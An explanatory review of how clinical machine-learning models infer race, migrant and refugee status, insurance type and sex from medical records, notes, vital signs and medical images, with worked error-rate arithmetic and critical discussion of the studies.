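# Bias in Clinical AI and the Inference of Race, Migrant Status and Other Sensitive Attributes from Medical Records

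## Medical records, sensitive attributes and measures of error

Researchers train machine-learning models on digital medical records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or readmission. These models can also infer facts about patients that are not stated in the data. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted the words that name a patient's race from nursing notes at two US hospitals. Models trained on the remaining text could still distinguish Black patients from White patients at a rate well above chance, while physicians who read some of the same notes did barely better than chance.

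Race, religion and immigration status are sensitive attributes, meaning traits whose use or disclosure can harm the person who has them. Hospitals still have good reasons to know them. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) points out that an organisation cannot correct disparities without detecting them. The same entry in a patient's record can therefore expose her to harm or help show that patients who share the trait get worse care.

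### What a record contains and what it lacks

An electronic medical record (EMR) is a patient's digital file. Some people use that term only for a single practice's file and call one that several providers share an "electronic health record", but the difference hardly affects what a model can learn. The US government's introduction, *Electronic Health Records*, lists the usual contents: billing data, demographics, diagnoses, medications, allergies, immunisation dates, vital signs, test results, radiology images, and the progress notes that staff write.

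Some of the data in a medical record is structured. A diagnosis, for example, is entered as a code from a fixed vocabulary, so it means the same thing in every record and a program can count it. The notes are free text, which *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* describes as rich in context but hard to analyse, because it follows no standard. Both kinds of data can contain a proxy, a variable that carries information about a trait without naming it. For example, a request for an interpreter is a proxy for migrant status, and a postcode in a segregated city is a proxy for race.

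Clinicians collect this information for treatment and billing, which explains many of the gaps. Patients who see their doctor frequently tend to have more complete records, according to *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, because the doctor has had more chances to write things down. Other patients distrust the health system and withhold information or avoid care, which *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* lists among the reasons some groups are underrepresented. Fields are therefore rarely blank at random. Researchers usually either exclude patients with no recorded race or fill the blanks with estimates, and *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* warns that either approach may introduce bias. Excluding these patients may leave researchers studying the people who visit often and answer questions,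 while using estimates carries the errors in those estimates into the results.

Recording race poses further problems, beginning with the choice of categories. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) explains that US record systems start from a list specified by HL7, a standards body, but that each health system can adapt it. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) compared three children's health systems in Michigan whose lists had 6, 17 and 49 racial categories. The shortest list had no entry for Middle Eastern or North African, so a child of Lebanese parents would probably be recorded as "White" or "other" in that system and as Middle Eastern in the other two.

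Field names can mislead too. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, describe a children's hospital in Kansas City where the "Ethnicity" field offered only a Hispanic option and "Nationality" meant ethnic background rather than citizenship. Staff and families sometimes found this confusing, and because the nationality question was optional, staff did not always ask it. A child with several identities could easily be recorded under only one. Asking strangers about race at a registration desk is also awkward, and both Cowden and colleagues and Freed and colleagues describe staff who avoid the question and enter what they assume.

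Clinics often leave immigration status out of medical records deliberately, so what looks like poor data to a researcher may be proper practice. Physicians for Human Rights' *Health Care and U.S. Immigration Enforcement* advises clinicians not to ask about status unless they have to, and to store any answer apart from the medical record. Some clinicians must ask because of a state law or an insurance rule. When the question is required for insurance, the California Academy of Family Physicians' *2025 Healthy Harbors Chapter 4 Protecting Information Collected From Your Patients* (2025) recommends that staff leave the answer out of the record, or at least confine it to confidential sections.

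### Self-reported, recorded and inferred labels

To study any of these traits, a researcher needs a label for each patient, which can be self-reported, recorded or inferred. A self-reported label is the patient's own answer. A recorded label is the entry in the patient's file, which may be the patient's answer or a clerk's guess, and the entry often doesn't show which. An inferred label is an estimate produced by a rule or model from information such as the patient's surname, address or clinical notes.

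Self-report is the usual standard for judging the other two. It is the preferred method under US federal standards, and most validation studies treat it as the truth, but it is imperfect. Freed and colleagues observe that race is a social construct and that no absolute gold standard for it will ever exist. For children, it is also unclear whose report to use, since a mother, a father and a teenager may each answer differently. Answers also depend on the options on the form.

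Self-reported and recorded labels are easily confused. In the redacted-notes study, Adam and colleagues took each patient's "self-reported race" from the hospital's records. Strictly speaking, their models predicted a recorded label, and its accuracy depends on how registration staff collect and enter it. This probably doesn't overturn the finding, but the same caution applies to most work in the field.

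Organizations infer sensitive attributes because self-reported data is hard to get. Bogen and colleagues describe how US health insurers, unable to persuade most members to state their race, began estimating it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are probabilities, and experts have recommended using them only for group statistics and keeping them out of individuals' clinical records. Suppose a method correctly gives each of 1,000 people a 70% chance of being Hispanic. The estimate that about 700 of them are Hispanic is useful, but recording all 1,000 as Hispanic would make about 300 of the records wrong.

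### Migrants, refugees, asylum seekers and undocumented people

"Migrant" has no agreed legal meaning. The IOM, the United Nations body for migration, uses it as an umbrella term that includes people who move within their own country. WHO's *Refugee and migrant health* (2026) cites a narrower UN definition of an international migrant: anyone who changes their country of usual residence, whatever their legal status or reasons. For work on medical records, the most practical meaning is a person living outside their country of birth, whatever their legal status, though each study uses its own definition. *Comparing regular expression and machine learning approaches to predict immigrant status* (Garies, Meaney and colleagues, 2026) relied on a questionnaire that asked patients in Toronto whether they were born in Canada. That question would class a woman who was born in Toronto, grew up in Hong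 Kong and came back at thirty as a non-migrant, although she is a migrant by the UN definition.

The 1951 Refugee Convention, as quoted by the British charity network NACCOM, defines a refugee as someone who is outside their own country, is unable or unwilling to return, and has a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The UN refugee agency also includes people who flee armed conflict or serious public disorder. An asylum seeker has asked for protection as a refugee and is waiting for a final decision. Raphael, Barton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comparing the health of refugee and asylee patients* that in the United States, refugees receive permission to enter before they travel, while asylum seekers apply after they arrive and become "asylees" if they succeed.

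Nearly every refugee is also a migrant under the birthplace definition, and global migration statistics often count refugees as migrants. UNHCR's *'Refugees' and 'Migrants'* (2016) objects to calling refugees migrants in public debate, because "migrant" suggests a free choice and hides the protections that states owe to refugees. The objection is fair, and the distinction also matters for clinical models, since a model that identifies people born abroad does not identify which of them are refugees.

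An undocumented person lacks legal permission to be in the country, perhaps because they entered without authorisation or because their visa expired. The United Nations' library thesaurus lists the term under the entry *Irregular Migrants*, a near synonym.

Medical records rarely show clearly who is a migrant or what legal status they have. A doctor may have a medical reason to note a patient's birthplace, which never changes. Few clinical tasks require a patient's legal status, which is decided by an immigration authority and can change suddenly. In *Development and Validation of a Primary Care Electronic Health Record Phenotype*, Pathak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that British family doctors do not routinely record migration. They may do so when a patient needs an interpreter, for example, or when disease risks in the country of origin affect a clinical decision. The codes they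 use are a mix of foreign birthplace, visa status and first language. A code for Arabic as a first language could apply to a Syrian refugee, a surgeon recruited from Egypt or a Londoner whose parents came from Iraq.

Researchers who need a patient's legal immigration category usually get it from a source other than the clinic's records. The Ontario study *Medical imaging utilization in migrants compared with nonmigrants* took it from the Canadian government's immigration database. Raphael and colleagues identified refugees and asylees in a San Francisco clinic mainly through a separate health-screening database. They identified other immigrants by language, need for an interpreter or country of origin. They classed some patients as US-born because the file mentioned no other place or language, which they acknowledge can misclassify people. There may be no outside source for undocumented patients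 because, according to WHO, official statistics leave out irregular migrants.

### Measures of error

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, which means it flags 80% of the people who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, which means it gives a negative result to 90% of the people who don't.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
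| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Both figures sound good, yet of the 170 people with a positive result only 80 are ill. That share, 80/170 or 47%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). It falls short of the other two numbers because there are nine times as many healthy people as ill ones, so a small error rate among the healthy still produces a crowd of false alarms. In general, with *p* for the share of people who are ill,

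PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The same formula applies when a model infers a trait instead of a test detecting a disease. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have the trait, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 other patients, so its PPV is about 7%. Anyone acting on that list would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the people on it, which matters a great deal if the trait is immigration status.

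Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a model without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model in the redacted-notes study reached 0.83 on the Boston notes, so it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one White patient about 83 times in 100. Because the AUC does not depend on how common the trait is, a model can have a high AUC but a low PPV when the trait is rare.

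A model is well calibrated if its risk scores match how often patients turn out to be ill. Among patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20 in every 100 turn out to be ill. Halving every score would not change the ranking of patients or the AUC, but the model would then understate everyone's risk, and a doctor who treats patients with scores above 15% would miss people who need treatment.

All these measures compare a model's output with a reference label. When the label is a clerk's guess, it may be wrong, and a correct output would then be counted as an error.

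### Four separate questions

Even if a model can predict race from these notes, we need to answer several further questions, each with its own evidence, before we can conclude that models trained on the notes discriminate.

If a classifier can predict a sensitive attribute from the data or from a model's internal state, the information is present there, and researchers say the attribute is encoded. The reasons for this can be harmless. For example, sickle cell disease is more common among Black patients, so a note that mentions it carries information about race, and no doctor would want that mention deleted. Adam and colleagues say that the ability to predict race is not harmful in itself.

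A model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays might encode race without its predictions depending on race at all. To show that the model uses race, a researcher has to examine the pneumonia predictions themselves, for example by removing the information about race and checking whether the predictions change. Even a highly accurate second classifier that predicts race from the same images cannot show whether the pneumonia model uses it.

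A model shows disparate performance when its error rates or calibration are worse for one group than for another. If 80 of the 100 ill patients in the earlier example come from a majority group and 20 from a minority, the test might catch 68 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. Overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it is 85% for the majority and 60% for the minority. Such a gap can arise even when the model doesn't use the trait, perhaps because the training data included few minority patients or because the disease looks different in them.

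It also matters who learns the trait. An asylum seeker may be glad that her doctor knows her situation, since the doctor can then ask about torture or arrange legal help, but terrified that an immigration officer might find out. The officer could learn it from one typed line in a progress note, without any model. With inference, somebody could also work it out from a file in which her doctor took care never to write it down.

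## How models recover race and other traits from clinical data

To find out whether medical data reveal a trait, researchers start with patients whose trait is already on file and turn each patient's data into numbers, called features. For notes, the simplest features are word counts, with one column for every word in the vocabulary. A classifier is a formula that turns the features into a score, and training adjusts the formula until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, gives each feature *x* a weight *w* and computes

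probability of the trait = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

and *b* is a constant. A word with a large positive weight pushes the estimate towards one group, and a word with a large negative weight pushes it towards the other. Researchers can therefore read the weights afterwards and see which words mattered. Neural networks and collections of decision trees can also pick up combinations of features, but they are harder to inspect.

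The last step is to test the classifier on patients it was not trained on. Adam and colleagues, for example, trained on 70% of their patients and tested on the other 30%, repeating this with ten random splits. Each patient's data must stay on one side of the split. If one X-ray of a man were in the training set and another in the test set, a network could match his ribs to his label without learning anything about race. A harder test uses patients from another hospital, which shows whether the classifier has merely learned patterns specific to one institution.

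### Nursing notes

Adam and colleagues used notes on about 28,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and 30,000 at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. They deleted words that name a race, and from the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names, because these could stand in for race. The best classifier, which combined logistic regression with decision trees, predicted race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. An earlier attempt on the Boston data reached only 0.62, which Adam and colleagues attribute to its grouping of all non-White patients into one category.

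Terms for illnesses, such as "sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension), were among the words that best predicted that a patient was Black. Sickle cell disease and asthma are more common among Black patients.

Other words depend more on what nurses choose to write down. Among married women in Boston, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, while "family members" appeared more often in the notes of Black patients. In New York, nurses used "demanding" in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. "Difficult" is harder to interpret because it can be a fair clinical remark, as in "difficult stick", which means a patient whose veins are hard to find. But "very difficult" was also more common in notes about Black patients.

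The words about skin are the most worrying. "Reddened", "pale", "bruising" and "ecchymotic" (bruised) were all associated with White patients, although nurses should record these signs in everyone. Redness and bruising can be harder to see on dark skin, and dermatology textbooks show few examples of dark skin. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the notes alone cannot prove that nurses overlooked injuries in Black patients, but the possibility should be investigated because intensive-care patients who cannot move are prone to skin damage.

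A few of the words are proxies that the redaction missed, such as "baptist", "bible", "kosher" and "hebrew". "Russian" was the strongest predictor of White race in New York, but it probably indicates a patient's language or birthplace at least as much as their race.

Deleting more words only partly hides a patient's race. When Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC for predicting race fell from 0.83 to 0.73, still far above chance. The remaining signal comes from thousands of ordinary words, each contributing a little.

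They also showed ten redacted Boston notes, five about Black patients and five about White patients, to 42 physicians. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. Those who claimed to have "some idea" did worse, at 40%. Overall, the physicians tended to guess White, so they identified 70% of the White patients but only 37% of the Black patients.

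This survey is weaker evidence that models infer race from notes better than physicians do than it first appears. The researchers chose four notes their model had classified correctly, four it had misclassified and two on which it was unsure, so the model would also have scored about 50% on these ten. The best classifiers also had every note from a patient's stay, whereas the physicians judged single notes. The survey does suggest that doctors usually can't tell a patient's race from a redacted note. A doctor supervising a treatment model would therefore struggle to notice if it relied on race, a possibility that Adam and colleagues explored in a separate simulation.

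### Diagnosis codes and vital signs

Race can also be inferred without free text. In *RIDDLE*, Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018) used a small neural network to fill in missing race and ethnicity for medical research. They took 1.65 million patients from Chicago and New York and gave the network each patient's age, sex and diagnosis codes, about 15,000 possible features in all. The network classified each patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Other.

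The model chose correctly for 66.8% of patients, but always answering "Other" would have been right for 53.2%, the share of patients in that class. The average AUC across the four classes, 0.833, is a fairer measure. Logistic regression reached 0.807, so a much simpler method could recover most of the signal.

Sickle cell anaemia pointed towards the Black and Hispanic classes and Lyme disease towards the White class, as a doctor might expect. But seven of the ten most informative codes record things like routine check-ups, screening mammograms, HIV counselling and laboratory examinations rather than illnesses. Codes like these reflect who gets preventive care, and perhaps also how each hospital bills. If the hospitals in the two cities coded visits differently and served different populations, the network could have gained some of its accuracy by learning to tell hospitals apart.

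Even a few vital signs carry some information about a patient's race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) used data from American intensive care units to predict recorded race or ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The study matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Its tuned decision-tree model separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.74. When patients were matched on exact age, the AUC was 0.78, so age differences don't explain the result.

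In this case, Velichkovska and colleagues traced much of the signal to the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Earlier research had found that skin colour affects the reading. Doctors can also measure oxygen through a line in an artery, and skin colour doesn't affect that measurement. The researchers compared models that used heart rate, breathing rate and one of the two oxygen readings. The AUC was 0.72 with the oximeter and 0.60 with the arterial line. Typical oximeter readings were 99 for Black patients and 98 for White patients, while the arterial readings were almost identical, at 97.6 and 97.4. A classifier with a day's worth of readings can use a one-point difference that a nurse would ignore.

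In the same comparison for blood pressure, the AUC was almost identical for an arm cuff (0.64) and an arterial line (0.63). How often staff took measurements was barely informative (0.57). With arterial measurements only, the AUC was still 0.64, and nobody has explained the remaining signal. It may come from patient selection, since doctors decide who gets an arterial line, or from differences in illness that the severity score misses. In patients with heart failure, the tuned model did no better than chance, though that subgroup was presumably small.

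Laboratory values are an obvious candidate for the same treatment, but a comparable study that predicts race from them alone is hard to find.

### X-rays and scans

Models predict race most accurately from medical images. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict self-reported race from nine collections of X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. The three largest together held chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta. On these, the networks distinguished each group (Asian, Black and White patients) from the rest with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The AUCs were at least 0.91 when each network was tested on the other hospitals' X-rays. For chest CT scans, the AUC was 0.96, or about 0.9 at other hospitals. For mammograms, it was 0.81.

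Radiologists had widely assumed that a scan doesn't show a patient's race, so Gichoya and colleagues checked whether the networks were detecting something simpler, such as body size or diseases that are more common in one group. The table gives the main tests on chest X-rays, with AUCs for identifying Black patients where the researchers reported results for each group separately.

| What the model had to work with | AUC |
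|---|---|
| The full X-ray | about 0.98 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.61 (Boston), 0.57 (Stanford) |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.65 |
| X-rays with no disease finding | 0.95 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, mainly bone, dimmed | 0.96 (Boston), 0.94 (Stanford) |
| X-rays, after training on data with equal disease rates across groups | 0.75 |

Most of these results count against the simple explanations. If the networks had been detecting disease, for instance, they should have failed on X-rays that showed none, but they did not. In the last row, however, equalising disease rates cut the AUC to 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest. A smaller training set could also have lowered the score, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding patients. The bone test was crude because, as the researchers acknowledge,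 dimming bright pixels may leave some bone visible.

Gichoya and colleagues also deliberately degraded the images. One filter left only fine texture, so that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were looking at an X-ray, but the networks still identified race well. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. Restricting the data to one machine or one hospital location made little difference. The team never found the feature responsible, and it is quite possible that no single feature is.

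An earlier study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour et al., 2020), reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race on a set of 1,296 X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the result was low because the earlier team trained a network on other hospitals' images and then adjusted only its final layers.

The work by Jabbour and colleagues also gives reason for caution about traits other than race. Their network predicted from chest X-rays whether a patient had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Predicting from the patient's age alone gave the same AUC. The network had focused on joints and the edges of bones, which change with age, so it had probably learned to estimate age and nothing about insurance itself.

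Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, excluded everyone aged 65 or over, because Americans of that age generally have public insurance whatever their income. They also excluded X-rays that showed disease or medical devices. Their best network could still distinguish public from private insurance, with an AUC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford. With randomly shuffled labels, the AUC fell to 0.51, which is close to chance. A model given only age group, race and sex reached 0.59, and networks trained on White patients alone did about as well as before in Boston and slightly worse at Stanford. The X-rays therefore seem to contain some information about insurance type beyond what age, race and sex explain.

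It is much less clear what that trace consists of. Chen and colleagues favour physical effects of poverty, such as poor nutrition and chronic stress, partly because the signal was strongest in data from a single hospital. That argument isn't very convincing, because one hospital can own many X-ray machines, and staff usually X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable one. If patients with public insurance arrive more often through the emergency department, the network could be detecting the machine or the patient's posture. An AUC of 0.70 is also modest. AuntMinnie's *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays* reported an earlier study in which the AUC at an urban hospital was 0.997 for sex but only 0.675 for insurance.

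### Models that nobody trained to predict race

In most studies so far, researchers trained a classifier specifically to detect the trait. Hospitals rarely do this. They are more likely to deploy a model that detects disease or summarises notes, so it matters whether such a model also learns to recognise race.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the Gichoya study, tested this directly. The team trained a network to detect disease in the Boston chest X-rays, then froze it and removed its final layer. The remaining network turned each X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers it had learned to compute for finding disease. The team trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict race from those numbers. The probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, well below 0.98, but nobody had given the disease network any information about race.

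Newer work applies the same method to foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data and reused for many tasks. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used three of these models to compute embeddings for the X-rays of 15,000 Stanford patients. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding, still detected information about patients' sex, race and age.

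Askari and Golnari's probes could use only numbers that were already fixed, whereas Gichoya and colleagues, who also used Stanford X-rays, could adjust an entire network to detect race. A probe's score is best read as a minimum, because a more flexible probe or more training data might recover more information.

Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, tried to recover patients' recorded sex from five models' embeddings of brain scans. The best results on two datasets were 90.9% and 95.5%, averaging the accuracy for men and for women, so guessing would give 50%. The datasets had only 150 and 69 people, and men's brains are larger on average, which makes sex easier to infer than race. Still, anyone who shares embeddings in place of scans should assume they reveal sex.

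Language models can also pick up signs of a patient's race from clinical text. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) gave hospital discharge summaries from Boston to two of Google's Gemma-2 models. They analysed the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, yet a single feature distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

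That feature responded to the words "African American" and to pregnancy complications that are more common among Black women. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The nursing-note classifiers had learned their associations from hospital records labelled by race, whereas Gemma-2 had formed these during general training, before Ahsan and Wallace gave it any patient records. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and a single feature captures only a small part of what a model represents, so a score above 0.72 is probably possible with a current language model.

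### How far these results reach

If the scores for Black and White patients follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83, the best result for the Boston nursing notes, corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 75% each. About 10% of the patients in that study were Black. Among 1,000 patients with the same mix, the model would correctly flag 75 of the 100 Black patients as Black and wrongly flag 225 of the 900 White ones, so three quarters of those flagged would be White. With an AUC of 0.98, as for chest X-rays, sensitivity and specificity would be about 93%, and roughly 60% of those flagged would be Black. Notes are therefore a poor source for inferring a particular patient's race, and X-rays are a fairly good one. However, a model that makes thousands of treatment decisions can produce unequal results from a much weaker signal than is needed to infer one patient's race.

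Most of the tasks were also simpler than those a model would face in practice. Adam and colleagues, Ahsan and Wallace, and Velichkovska and colleagues all had models choose between two groups. Velichkovska and colleagues left out Asian American and Native American patients because there were too few, and Gichoya and colleagues excluded Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded them inconsistently. None of these studies shows how a model would classify a patient of mixed ancestry, or how well it would work in a clinic where patients come from many countries.

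Many of these studies use data from the same hospitals. Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston publishes its data for research, and its patients appear in the work on nursing notes, discharge summaries, chest X-rays and insurance. Stanford's chest X-rays appear almost as often. The New York notes and the Emory X-rays show that the findings on race are not limited to Boston, and the vital-signs data came from 208 hospitals. But every study of race described here used American patients.

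Errors in the labels probably matter less for images than for notes. If staff had recorded race wrongly at random for one patient in ten, no model could have reached an AUC of 0.98 against those records. But a high AUC doesn't rule out consistent errors. If clerks enter race by looking at the patient, a model trained on those entries will learn to predict the clerks' impressions.

These models pick up a mixture of signals: an oximeter's response to skin colour, an inherited disease, a patient's church, a nurse's choice of adjective and, in X-rays, something that nobody has identified. It is misleading to describe this as detecting a biological fact. Gichoya and colleagues define race by how people see themselves and how others see them, and point out that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. Both the signals and the racial categories used on forms would differ in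 a country with a different history.

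## Inferring refugee and migrant status from records

Doctors have good medical reasons to ask where a patient was born. For example, a person can carry latent tuberculosis for decades without symptoms, and a short course of drugs greatly reduces the risk of illness. Fischer, Qian and colleagues (2022), who developed and validated an algorithm to identify patients born in countries with high rates of tuberculosis, report that people born abroad accounted for 71% of US tuberculosis cases in 2020, mostly through old infections that had become active. Guidelines therefore prioritize testing people from countries where the disease is common. But at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, records lacked a country of birth for 73% of patients in Southern California and 54% in Northern California.

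In their San Francisco clinic, Raphael and colleagues found a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder in 14% of refugees and asylees but only 4% of other immigrants. High blood pressure was less common in refugees and asylees (8%) than in other immigrants (32%). The refugees and asylees were on average about twelve years younger, which must explain some of the difference in blood pressure. They had also all been offered a health assessment that screens for mental illness, so doctors may have found cases that would have gone unnoticed in other patients. Even so, a clinic that treated all its foreign-born patients as one group would miss a large difference in what they need.

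Researchers also want to know patients' migrant status to measure the effects of policy. In 2018 the US government announced that it planned to count the use of more public benefits against immigrants who applied for permanent residence. In *Self-Pay Emergency Department Visits by Undocumented Patients After 2018 Public Charge Announcement*, Haro-Ramos, Axeen and colleagues (2026) found that the share of emergency visits without any insurance payment at Los Angeles County's public hospitals then rose by 2.1 percentage points more among patients they classed as "likely undocumented" than among US-born patients. They had to infer who was undocumented because the hospitals' records did not include immigration status.

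The simplest way to learn whether a patient is a refugee or migrant is to ask the patient. When that isn't practical, researchers search records for relevant codes or notes for phrases that suggest it, train a model to predict it, or match the clinic's patients against a separate list of refugees.

### Code lists in British primary care

Pathak and colleagues listed 434 codes that British family doctors can use to record information about migration. Of these, 225 indicate a birthplace outside the UK, 183 indicate a first or main language other than English, and 26 refer to visa status or a non-UK origin. The team then searched the de-identified records of 16,071,111 patients from 1997 to 2018 and found at least one of the codes for 403,768 patients (2.51%).

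Some codes are stronger evidence of migration than others, so the team sorted patients by certainty. Those with a birthplace or visa code were "definite" migrants (44%), those with only a language code were "probable" (54%), and those with only an origin code were "possible" (2%). The "probable" group, more than half of the total, may include people born in Britain.

To see how many migrants the codes missed, Pathak and colleagues compared their results with official statistics on country of birth.

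| Group | Coded as migrants | Born abroad, official figures |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, 2004 | 0.79% | 8.89% |
| All patients, 2018 | 3.64% | 14.2% |
| Aged 0–15, 2011 | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Aged 25–34, 2011 | 5.2% | 25.2% |
| Aged 85 and over, 2011 | 0.6% | 7.8% |

By 2018 the codes identified about a quarter of the expected number of migrants, up from less than a tenth in 2004. The health service paid practices to record patients' first language between 2008 and 2011, which may explain part of the increase. The use of language codes also grew faster than the use of birthplace codes.

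Older migrants are the hardest to identify. Many arrived before doctors kept computerised records, and nobody added the code later. Children are easier to identify, probably because vaccinations and developmental checks give staff more chances to ask. Relying on language codes also misses people from English-speaking countries such as Australia and Ireland. White British people make up 12.6% of the foreign-born population in the census but only 1.7% of the coded migrants whose ethnicity was known. Asian patients are overrepresented, and Pathak and colleagues suggest that doctors may consider migration more relevant to them.

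Some migrants have no record to search. New arrivals are less likely to register with a family doctor, and asylum seekers and undocumented people often go to charity clinics instead. Some fear that the health service will pass their details to immigration officials. The code list therefore works least well for some of the people migrant health researchers most want to study.

This comparison used only totals, and nobody checked whether individual patients were labelled correctly. If some of the coded patients were born in Britain, the list included fewer than a quarter of the migrants. The patients without a code are also an imperfect comparison group. If the practices had the national share of migrants in 2018 and every code was correct, about 11% of uncoded patients would still have been born abroad.

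This may be tolerable for research on averages, but the list would be a poor way to decide which individual patients need an interpreter or a tuberculosis test. The coded migrants resembled those in the census in sex and region of birth, with 35% from Europe against 37% in the census, and 35% from the Middle East and Asia in both. Members of the same team have since used the list, with its three levels of certainty, in *Migrants’ primary care utilisation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic in England*.

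### Text rules and machine learning in Toronto

Doctors write many things in their notes that they never enter as codes, so the notes might work better than the codes. Garies and colleagues tested this at a family practice of about 80 doctors in downtown Toronto, attached to St. Michael's Hospital. Since 2013 the practice had been asking patients in the waiting room to complete an electronic questionnaire on topics such as language, income, housing and whether they were born in Canada. Only about a third had completed it, and the team wanted to know whether they could infer the missing answers from the records.

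The study included 12,998 patients who had answered yes or no to the birthplace question and whose records held at least one diagnosis code, one service billing code and one clinical note. Of these, 5,790 (44.5%) said they were born outside Canada. The researchers used only record entries staff had made up to the date each patient answered.

For the first method, a panel of family doctors, data specialists and patient advisers wrote 17 search patterns (regular expressions) for terms that suggest immigration, including misspellings and abbreviations. The program labelled a patient as an immigrant if any pattern matched.

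The second method was XGBoost, a machine-learning program that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it. The researchers gave it each patient's age and sex, and counts of 124,574 different words, 438 diagnosis codes and 272 service codes. They trained it on 7,808 patients, used another 2,635 to choose between 50 settings, and kept 2,555 for the final test of both methods.

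| | Text rules | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 5.2% | 53.1% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 83.2% |
| PPV | 96.8% | 72.6% |
| AUC | – | 0.746 |

The test group included 1,164 people born abroad. Judging by the percentages, the text rules found about 61 of them and wrongly flagged two people born in Canada. XGBoost found about 618, missed about 546, and wrongly flagged about 234. It classified roughly 69% of patients correctly, whereas labelling everyone as Canadian-born would have been correct for 54%.

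A researcher could use the text rules to find a small group of patients who are almost certainly immigrants, but Garies and colleagues warn that this group may not resemble other immigrants. The rules miss nineteen in every twenty immigrants and find only those whose doctors had some reason to write about immigration, perhaps because it was causing the patient trouble.

XGBoost probably did better because it could use words that the panel had not thought of. The informative words included country names, and the model also used age, smoking and certain illnesses. But the list of important features changed each time the researchers trained the model, which is common when there are many more words than patients and several words carry similar information. These changes make the model hard to explain to a doctor and are a reason not to read much into any single word.

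The risk scores differed from the share of patients born abroad by about 4 percentage points on average and by nearly 14 points at worst. Accuracy varied little by sex or age group, although sensitivity was poor in every group. Because the label records only whether a patient was born abroad, it cannot show whether the model was better at identifying recent arrivals than people who arrived as infants decades ago.

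Garies and colleagues concluded that neither method was accurate enough to use, and that clinics should keep asking patients directly. That conclusion seems right for a clinic, because a question takes a minute, the patient can decline to answer, and the answer is usually correct. The practice has since launched a new version of its questionnaire and added a staff member whose job includes improving the response rate.

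### What the notes leave out

The team also read a small random sample of the records the methods misclassified. Most of the missed immigrants had nothing in their records that indicated immigration. When a method wrongly flagged someone, sometimes the questionnaire answer was mistaken or the notes were ambiguous about when the patient was born or came to Canada.

A better model could resolve some of the ambiguous cases. The XGBoost model used only word counts, so it could not distinguish a patient who "immigrated" from a patient whose mother did. A current language model can interpret the whole sentence. Garies and colleagues did not test one, so their AUC of 0.746 does not establish the limit of what is possible in 2026.

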